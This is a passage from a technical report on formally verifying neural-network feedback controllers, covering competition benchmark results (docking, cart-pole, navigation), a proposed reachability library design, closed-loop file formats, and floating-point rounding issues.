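Splitting the starting set cannot realistically close that gap. Covering the full set with parts of that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, analyses, which is about 300,000 years on one core at JuliaReach's speed of about 10 seconds each. Somewhat larger parts might also work, but JuliaReach would more likely need a better way to connect the network and the plant, because it loses the link between the state and the control input.

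CORA took only 33 seconds, possibly because its polynomial zonotopes can represent a curved relation between state and control, while CROWN-Reach's bounds are linear. On the double pendulum, however, CROWN-Reach succeeded and CORA did not.

### Docking: a speed limit with almost no margin

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches a target, and its speed may be at most

0.2 + 0.002054 × (distance to the target).

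Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the requirement is nonlinear. Sasaki and colleagues give this nonlinearity as the reason the benchmark remains unsolved.

The starting set is at least as likely a cause. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and both velocity components between −0.28 and 0.28. At the nearest corner the distance is 99.0, so the speed limit is 0.403, less than 2% above the highest starting speed of 0.396. If the spacecraft headed for the target from there at that speed without using its thrusters, it would exceed the limit after about 11 seconds. A proof must therefore show that the network slows the spacecraft in time from every such state.

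JuliaReach's result supports this explanation. With the velocity range halved to ±0.14, JuliaReach proves the same nonlinear requirement in 7 seconds. The highest starting speed is then 0.198, about half the limit. CORA's developers also report that their computed set grows uncontrollably while simulated runs remain stable. This growth would be a problem with a linear requirement too. The plant is linear, so most of the excess growth probably comes from the network's 512 tanh neurons and from passing wide sets between network and plant 40 times.

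Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but nobody has proved it. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) analyses the same spacecraft with a different controller, so its results do not establish whether the benchmark's controller is safe.

### Cart-pole: 500 control periods

The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool has to pass a set through the network 500 times in 10 seconds, ten times as often as for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that errors build up over these repetitions. The requirement is also strict, because the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within ±0.001 from 8 seconds onwards.

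CORA proved this in 227 seconds after its developers cut the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its width. The smaller set has only 2.6% of the original volume. A grid of 81 boxes this size, three per dimension, could cover the full starting set. CORA would need about five hours to verify them all if none were harder than the central one. The competition results include no such run, and the outer boxes may well be harder because the pole starts further from upright.

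One tool, GoTube, did verify cart-pole for the full starting set in 2024, taking 40 seconds. Its guarantee is weaker because it samples runs and returns a statistical result with a chosen level of confidence, in this case 90%.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

In the navigation benchmark, a robot starts near the point (3, 3) and has to reach the area around the origin without hitting a square obstacle in between. The benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. The developers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. For the other, they represented the uncertainty about each state as a set and updated the weights using the network's behaviour on the entire set.

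The second controller was easier to verify for all the tools that propagate sets. The times are in seconds, and the last two rows come from Akinwande and colleagues' discrete-time version of the benchmark.

| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 135, with 640 parts | 22, with 25 parts |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | 7.6 |
| CORA, discrete time | 265 | 7.4 |
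| CLIPPER, discrete time | 865 | 106 |

CORA's time fell by a factor of 181 in the competition because it had to split the starting set repeatedly for the ordinary controller. CROWN-Reach's time fell by a factor of 6. GoTube, which does not pass sets through the network, took 5.0 seconds with each controller in 2024. The speedup therefore seems to come from tools being able to enclose the network's output more tightly, not from the robot's task becoming simpler.

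This is good evidence that two networks of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. It is weaker evidence that set-based training caused the difference, because there is only one network of each kind and two ordinary training runs can also produce different controllers. The second robot's path may also leave more room around the obstacle. The competition does not compare how well the two controllers perform, so its results would not show any loss in driving quality. Still, for someone who can choose how to train a controller, set-based training is worth trying before buying more computing time.

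### What has changed since 2025

The benchmarks and the server stayed the same, so the results are directly comparable with those in the neural category's *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. The star-set tool NNV dropped out, but other tools had also solved every case it solved in 2025. The four remaining tools proved and refuted essentially the same cases as before.

The largest changes are in JuliaReach's running times, after its developers reworked the Taylor-model code:

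| Benchmark | 2024 (s) | 2025 (s) | 2026 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | 184 | 232 | 66 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 1,520 | 2,399 | 825 |
| Single pendulum | 14.0 | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| Unicycle | 36.7 | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

Part of JuliaReach's speed-up on TORA and the double pendulum only made up for a slowdown in 2025. Compared with 2024, it is 2.8 times as fast on TORA and 1.8 times as fast on the double pendulum, but slower on attitude control and navigation.

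Coverage grew between 2019 and 2024 but has hardly changed since. In 2019, when the neural category began, the three tools verified on average fewer than two of the five benchmarks. By 2024, docking and cart-pole were the only benchmarks that no tool with a strict guarantee could settle for the full starting set, and this was still true in 2026. The main gain after 2024 was CORA's 2025 proof for the ordinarily trained navigation controller, which CROWN-Reach had verified in 2024. The organisers planned in 2024 to add hybrid-automaton plants but had not done so by 2026.

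### An outside test in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues ran CORA, CROWN-Reach and immrax themselves in 2026, along with CLIPPER and two older tools. They replaced each differential equation with a forward Euler step, x + δf(x, u), where δ is the control period. Their twelve cases did not include the double pendulum or cart-pole. CLIPPER completed ten cases, CORA eight, immrax seven and CROWN-Reach four. No tool completed docking or the quadrotor, although CORA and CROWN-Reach had both verified the quadrotor in continuous time.

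These results do not contradict the competition's, because an Euler step can change how a system behaves. The single pendulum, for example, meets its requirement in continuous time with a sampled controller but violates it in the Euler version. CROWN-Reach also has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to modify its source code.

The test shows that good settings depend closely on the model. For cruise control, CORA crashed partway through when it used the zonotope order from its competition script. With a lower order, it finished in 60 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with 3 seconds for the continuous-time version on the competition server.

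## Building the library: structure, file formats, numerical safety and tests

CORA and JuliaReach contain most of the algorithms that a library for neural-network controllers needs. But their developers still write custom code for systems with several networks and tune the settings by hand. No 2026 benchmark tests a neural controller on a hybrid automaton with its own guards. A new library has to combine the existing algorithms in one loop that also handles these cases.

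### The main loop

The loop has two levels. `verify` manages parts of the starting set, and `analyse` follows one part through all K control periods of length δ.

```
verify(model, X0):
    parts = [X0]
    while parts is not empty:
        if time is up: return UNKNOWN
        P = take a part from parts
        run = search_for_violation(model, P)
        if run exists and validate(run): return FALSIFIED, run
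        if analyse(model, P) == SAFE: continue
        if P is too small to split: return UNKNOWN
        add split(P) to parts
    return VERIFIED

analyse(model, P):
    branches = [start_branch(P)]
    for k = 0, 1, ..., K-1:
        active = []
        for b in branches:                     # sample the state at k*δ
            add control(b) to active           # bound the network
        ended = []
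        while active is not empty:
            b = take a branch from active
            pipe = flow(b, until = (k+1)*δ)    # advance, input constant
            if pipe may break the property: return INCONCLUSIVE
            add the states of pipe at (k+1)*δ to ended
            for each guard g of b.mode that pipe touches:
                add merge(jump(pipe, g)) to active
            if there were too many jumps: return INCONCLUSIVE
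        branches = merge(ended)
    return SAFE
```

Suppose the state x of the plant with the two-ReLU controller starts between −1 and 1 and must lie within ±0.6 after one control period. `verify` searches for a violation and finds none, because the true range is ±0.5. Its first analysis gives ±0.75, which is inconclusive. It then splits the initial set at zero, so that each ReLU is either active or inactive throughout each half, and the second analysis gives the exact range and proves the requirement. If the limit were ±0.4, the search would find the run from x = 1 to x = 0.5, and the library would not need to compute the full reachable set.

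Some details of `analyse` are easy to get wrong:

- The property check comes before merging, because merging adds states that the system cannot reach.
- `control` returns several branches if the network can make different discrete decisions on the set.
- `jump` leaves the control input and the sampling clock unchanged, and each branch carries its crossing time as a parameter so that it ends at exactly (k+1)δ.
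- The limit on jumps stops the loop on models like the bouncing ball.

### The falsifier

`validate` encloses the simulated run in narrow sets and checks that at some instant the whole set lies inside the dangerous region. If the set only overlapped the region, the true state could still be outside it. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA and JuliaReach also enclose the run in narrow sets. CROWN-Reach instead refuted its VerticalCAS cases by random simulation.

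The library should return the complete run: the starting state, the disturbances, every discrete choice and the time of every jump. A user can then replay it in a separate simulator.

The falsifier can also test the library. If `analyse` reports a part as safe but a validated run from that part violates the property, the library has a bug.

### What each component must provide

| Component | Takes | Returns |
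|---|---|---|
| `control` | A branch at a reading | Branches whose input is a function of the state's parameters plus an error |
| `flow` | A branch and an end time | A flowpipe, and the set at the end time in the same parameters |
| `jump` | A flowpipe and a guard | Branches in the new mode |
| `merge` | Branches with the same mode, clock and controller memory | Fewer branches |
| Property check | A flowpipe | "Holds" or "may fail", with the direction in which the set exceeds the limit |
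| Falsifier | A part of the starting set | A run that another program can replay |

All of these depend on the set type. It has to represent the state and the control input together and give every parameter a permanent identification number. For the two-ReLU controller, the set after the network analysis looks like this, with z for the starting state and e₁ and e₂ for the errors of the two ReLU bounds:

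| | z | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The new state is x + 0.25u, so the library adds the rows column by column and gets 0.5, −0.125 and 0.125. The half-width is the sum of the absolute values, 0.75. Using a new parameter in place of z, as in JuliaReach's current join, would give a half-width of 1.75.

The set type needs these operations:

- apply a linear map or substitute one function into another;
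- add an error under a new identification number;
- restrict the parameters by a linear inequality, for guards and decisions;
- bound the set in a given direction;
- split the set along one parameter;
- simplify the set without touching a given list of parameters.

The interface that Bogomolov and colleagues describe for LazySets does not cover this. Two sets can each return the correct farthest point in every direction and still have lost the parameter they share.

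### Four ways to build it

A developer can extend JuliaReach or CORA, add a network component to SpaceEx, or write a new library in Python. The last column of the table assumes the new library uses TERA for the plant and auto_LiRPA for the network. A dash means a library's developers do not describe the feature.

| | JuliaReach | CORA | SpaceEx | New Python library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear plants | Yes | Yes | Only by approximation | Yes |
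| Guards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network bounds | Yes | Yes | — | Yes |
| Link between state and control | Lost at the join | Kept | — | Still to write |
| Network analysis on graphics processors | — | Yes | — | Yes |
| Runs without commercial software | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

JuliaReach is the best base for an open-source library. Its `solve` function alternates between an operator for continuous motion and an operator for jumps, so a developer can add the network as a third operator. The same code for set operations can also run in exact fractions instead of floating point. The main task is connecting the network to the plant. JuliaReach's drawbacks are the incorrect bounds from its Taylor-model solver, its lack of support for varying disturbances and the work of maintaining seven linked packages.

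CORA needs the least new code because it already keeps the link between state and control and reads both SpaceEx models and ONNX networks. Extending CORA is the faster option for a research group that has MATLAB, but the licence is a serious drawback for a public library. Geretti and colleagues mention rounding control in their descriptions of Ariadne, DynIbex and JuliaReach, but not of CORA.

SpaceEx is more useful as a source of models and as an independent check on linear plants than as a base for adding a network component. Adding one would preserve an analysis core that handles large linear plants and many guards, but the matrix would change in every control period, so the core would lose its speed advantage. Nonlinear plants would still need an approximation.

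Writing a new library in Python gives direct access to alpha-beta-CROWN, the strongest network verifier. Li and colleagues show that, with its programming interface, a user can write the function as an ordinary PyTorch model and get certified bounds or a verdict in a few lines. A developer who mainly wants to train verifiable controllers could start from immrax in JAX but would have to add sample-and-hold. TERA does its exact rounding with GNU MPFR, which runs on CPUs, so moving the plant analysis to GPUs would mean rewriting it.

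The amount of code needed is a weaker objection to writing a new library than it used to be, since coding agents can now write much of it, as they did for the network verifier vibecheck. Murray (2026) used AI tools to develop both the certifier in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* and the machine-checked proofs of its theory. A new reachability library would still need years of benchmark runs before users could trust it as much as the existing tools, which favours extending one of them.

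### One file for the whole loop

SpaceEx's XML format describes the hybrid automaton, ONNX describes the network, and VNN-LIB specifies the requirements on a network's inputs and outputs. None of them describes how the controller and the plant are connected.

The organisers of the 2026 neural category therefore shared the plants as plain code, such as MATLAB functions, and the requirements as a text file. They supplied the networks in ONNX and other formats, though two of TORA's controllers have no ONNX version. Sasaki and colleagues propose a standard like VNN-LIB for closed loops, or a single file with the connections, control period and requirement.

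For TORA's ReLU controller, such a file could look like this:

```
plant:
  x1' = x2
  x2' = -x1 + 0.1*sin(x3)
  x3' = x4
  x4' = u
controller:
  network:         tora_relu.onnx
  reads:           x1, x2, x3, x4
  preprocessing:   none
  postprocessing:  u = y - 10
  period:          1 s, first reading at 0 s
  between:         hold
  arithmetic:      real
start:    x1 in [0.6, 0.7],   x2 in [-0.7, -0.6],
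          x3 in [-0.4, -0.3], x4 in [0.5, 0.6]
property: always during [0 s, 20 s]: x1, x2, x3, x4 in [-2, 2]
```

Without the line for postprocessing, the input would be 10 too large, and so would x4 at the end of the first second. Each benchmark needs different processing. The unicycle's controller subtracts 20 from its network's output, two of TORA's controllers multiply theirs by 11, and the cart-pole network takes the sine and cosine of the pole's angle as inputs instead of the angle. The docking benchmark avoids the problem by including its processing steps in the network as extra linear layers, but that works only for linear processing.

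A complete format should require the following information, even where the entry is "none":

- the plant, as equations or as a reference to a SpaceEx model;
- every network file, and the rule that selects a network if there are several;
- which plant variable goes to which network input, and which output goes to which plant input;
- all preprocessing and postprocessing;
- the control period, the time of the first reading, any jitter or delay, and whether the input stays constant between readings;
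- the limits of each disturbance, and whether it can vary over time;
- the starting set and the time horizon;
- the property, with the time span in which it applies;
- the kind of arithmetic that the proof covers.

The entry for disturbances would prevent mismatches like the one between CORA's and JuliaReach's proofs in the traffic benchmark. A tool that does not support an entry should reject the file instead of changing the model.

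The property could also go into the plant's file. VeriLHyS can already check models in the temporal-logic extension of SpaceEx's format, according to EasyChair. The advantage of a separate loop file is that existing SpaceEx models and ONNX networks can stay unchanged.

### What VNN-LIB can express

VNN-LIB became a much better model for such a format with version 2.0, announced on 14 December 2025 (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so developers of different verifiers implemented incompatible variants. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, and had no way to specify the type of number.

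Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, a type system and an exact mathematical meaning for every query. Roy and colleagues encoded all three in the proof assistant Agda. A query can refer to several networks, to hidden layers, or to several copies of one network. The query declares only the shape and number type of each network's inputs and outputs, and the user assigns the ONNX files when starting the verifier. A developer can therefore re-export a network without rewriting its properties.

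A query is satisfiable if some input meets all its assertions. To prove that a controller's output never exceeds 2, the user asserts that it exceeds 2, and the answer "unsatisfiable" is the proof. A loop format would be easier to read if users stated the requirement directly.

Version 2.0 has no differential equations, time or modes, but its assertions can add and multiply variables, so it can describe a short discrete-time loop. For the two-ReLU example, a user could declare two copies of the network and assert that the second copy's input equals the first copy's input plus 0.25 times the first copy's output. A cart-pole run would need 500 copies, and the cart-pole equations contain a sine, which the language does not have.

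Parsers are already available for C++, Python and Julia, and Daggitt reports that they are 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. The VNN-LIB Python package can also convert new queries into the format of earlier competitions. A loop library can use these parsers for requirements on the network alone and copy the type declarations for its own format.

ONNX is the less precise part of the combination because it has no formal semantics. A working group started defining a semantics for a subset of ONNX in 2024 but had not announced a release date by 2026. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* tells users to specify the order of the input dimensions when they import a network, so the loop file should record this order. The library should also save the ONNX version with every result.

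### Rounding inside the library

Computers round almost every result, so an upper bound that is correct on paper can come out slightly too small. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the next number the format can represent is 16,777,218. The usual remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Here it gives the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218, which contains the true sum, 16,777,217.

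Geretti and colleagues write that Ariadne controls rounding in all its operations and that DynIbex accounts for round-off errors. JuliaReach's TMJets uses interval arithmetic, and Iraky and Sogokon use MPFR in TERA for the same purpose. These statements concern the plant analysis, so a developer who extends JuliaReach has to check separately that the zonotope code for networks, the conversions between set types and the guard intersections also round outward.

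Outward rounding does not protect against a wrong algorithm. The error that Qian and Platzer found in a JuliaReach bound was about ten billion times the rounding error of a single double-precision operation. An independent check of each step would catch both rounding errors and errors in the algorithm.

Accounting for rounding on GPUs can make the bounds too loose to use. Murray tested ERAN, a neural-network verifier that accounts for rounding, on five image classifiers. In single precision, the GPU version's rounding margins made most of its proofs fail on most of the models. A library that uses GPUs could compute in double precision, or use the fast bounds only to find good settings and then repeat the final proof on a CPU.

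### Rounding inside the controller

A correct proof about the network as a mathematical function may not apply to the deployed program, which uses floating-point arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) found inputs that contradicted the results of two network verifiers.

The order of additions affects the result, as does the precision. In double precision with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier tested in the paper missed this. The networks were built as attacks, so they show what can happen when a controller comes from an untrusted source,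 but they don't show how often ordinary networks go wrong.

Murray found that rounding invalidated some robustness proofs on three ordinary image classifiers, but only for input changes between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances users care about, 0.14 to 0.3, a search found no false proof. Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But single-precision numbers of that size are 0.0625 apart, so the addition destroys the small differences the output depends on. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the 9,549 proofs became false.

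A control library can easily account for this error by adding ±η to the control input in every period, where η is the most the program's output can differ from the exact network output. In the two-ReLU example, this widens the next set by 0.25η on each side, and the controller halves the excess in every later period, so the total widening stays below 0.5η per side. If the network instead picks the option with the highest score, a tiny error can change the decision, so the library has to follow every option whose score is within 2η of the best.

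The difficult part is finding η. Murray derives a bound for fully connected networks with a machine-checked proof, but the theory excludes tanh and sigmoid because their implementations also round. The quadrotor's sigmoid controller would therefore need an additional error bound for the sigmoid function. The bound must also match how the controller runs. ONNX files lack the detail for this, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), so the few existing studies usually analyse the network as a C program. For a small controller, the most reliable option is to generate C code with a fixed order of operations and deploy exactly that code.

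In VNN-LIB 2.0, a user who declares a network's numbers as `real` permits the verifier to ignore rounding in the network, and this choice is visible in the query. The loop file's entry for arithmetic should likewise show whether the verifier may ignore rounding.

### Settings without an expert

The linear category's random benchmarks show how tools perform without expert tuning. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues explain that the server draws a random stable system with five inputs and computes its reachable set with a chosen amount of over-approximation. It then places the dangerous states at the border of that set, so a much less precise tool cannot prove safety. The same method can generate unsafe systems to check that tools don't wrongly verify them as safe.

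| Variables | CORA (s) | JuliaReach (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.72 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 14.65 |
| 100 | 37.34 | 779, but the run crashed |
| 500 | 7.77 | — |
| 2,500 | 45.86 | — |
| 5,000 | 26.70 | — |

The results table lists a time for JuliaReach with 100 variables, but according to the text the run crashed, so it should not count as solved. CORA's times do not rise steadily with the number of variables, which suggests that the difficulty of each random system matters as much as its size.

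JuliaReach's script runs its zonotope algorithm with a time step of 0.01 and halves the step after every inconclusive result until it falls below 0.00001. That allows ten attempts, and the last one takes 512 times as many steps as the first. The script changes only the step size, so it can't fix a set that is too wide because of the zonotope order.

CORA's method for linear systems chooses all settings automatically during the analysis, an approach introduced in *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* (2020). *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) added a guaranteed bound on the distance between the computed set and the exact one. If the result is inconclusive given that bound, the algorithm reduces the permitted error and tries again, as SpaceEx's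 STC scenario does. CORA uses this algorithm for systems with up to 1,000 variables and a Krylov-based one for larger systems.

No comparable bound exists for a loop with a neural network, but the set type from this design offers a substitute. Every error has its own identification number, so the library can record its source. When a property check fails, the library adds up the contributions from each source in the direction of the failed limit and refines the source that contributes most. In the two-ReLU example, the half-width of 0.75 consists of 0.5 from the starting set and 0.25 from the ReLU bounds. The plant analysis contributes nothing, so shorter time steps would not help, but splitting the set at zero removes the entire 0.25.

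After the library merges branches or simplifies a set, it can no longer trace some errors to their source. It should label merging errors and simplification errors separately, so that it can keep more branches to reduce the former and more generators to reduce the latter.

### Work list and acceptance tests

The tests should run automatically after every change. In 2026, KeYmaera X failed a benchmark because its developers had introduced a bug while moving the program to a new version of its programming language. *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes a system that a new library can copy, in which one script runs each tool's whole evaluation and writes the results to a standard table. A common results file would also help prevent contradictions between a report's tables and its text, such as the one about JuliaReach's crash.

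Every test should also simulate thousands of runs and check that they stay inside the computed sets. A single run outside proves there is a bug. Even if all runs stay inside, this check can miss a small error near the boundary, so the test list also includes cases with known exact answers.

The simulator and falsifier come early because the later tests depend on them. Speed optimization comes last because a faster version is only useful if there is a correct one to compare it with.

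| Step | Work | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loop file, parser and simulator | Simulations match the benchmarks' original code, and the parser rejects a file with a missing entry |
| 2 | Falsifier with validated runs | It refutes the airplane and the "more robust" double pendulum, and a separate simulator reproduces both runs |
| 3 | Reliable plant steps | For x′ = x² from x = 1, the set at time 1/8 contains 8/7 at every tolerance, and Qian and Platzer's checker accepts the Laub–Loomis run |
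| 4 | Set type with shared parameters, and the join that uses it | The two-ReLU example gives ±0.75 after one period, and the library verifies the quadrotor from the full starting set |
| 5 | Guards between readings | In the example of the cart on rough ground, the set at the next reading contains the whole range from 1.100 to 1.200 |
| 6 | Several networks and discrete decisions | VerticalCAS runs from an ordinary loop file and gives all eight known results for the two fixed pilot strategies |
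| 7 | Rounding in the library and the controller | A million outputs of the deployed program lie within the computed bounds, both for an ordinary network and for a copy with Murray's large constants |
| 8 | Automatic refinement | With default settings, the library solves random loops that its developers have not seen, half of them unsafe, and gives no wrong answer |
| 9 | Parallel computation | TORA's 240 parts give the same results as in a sequential run, in less than a tenth of the time on 64 cores |
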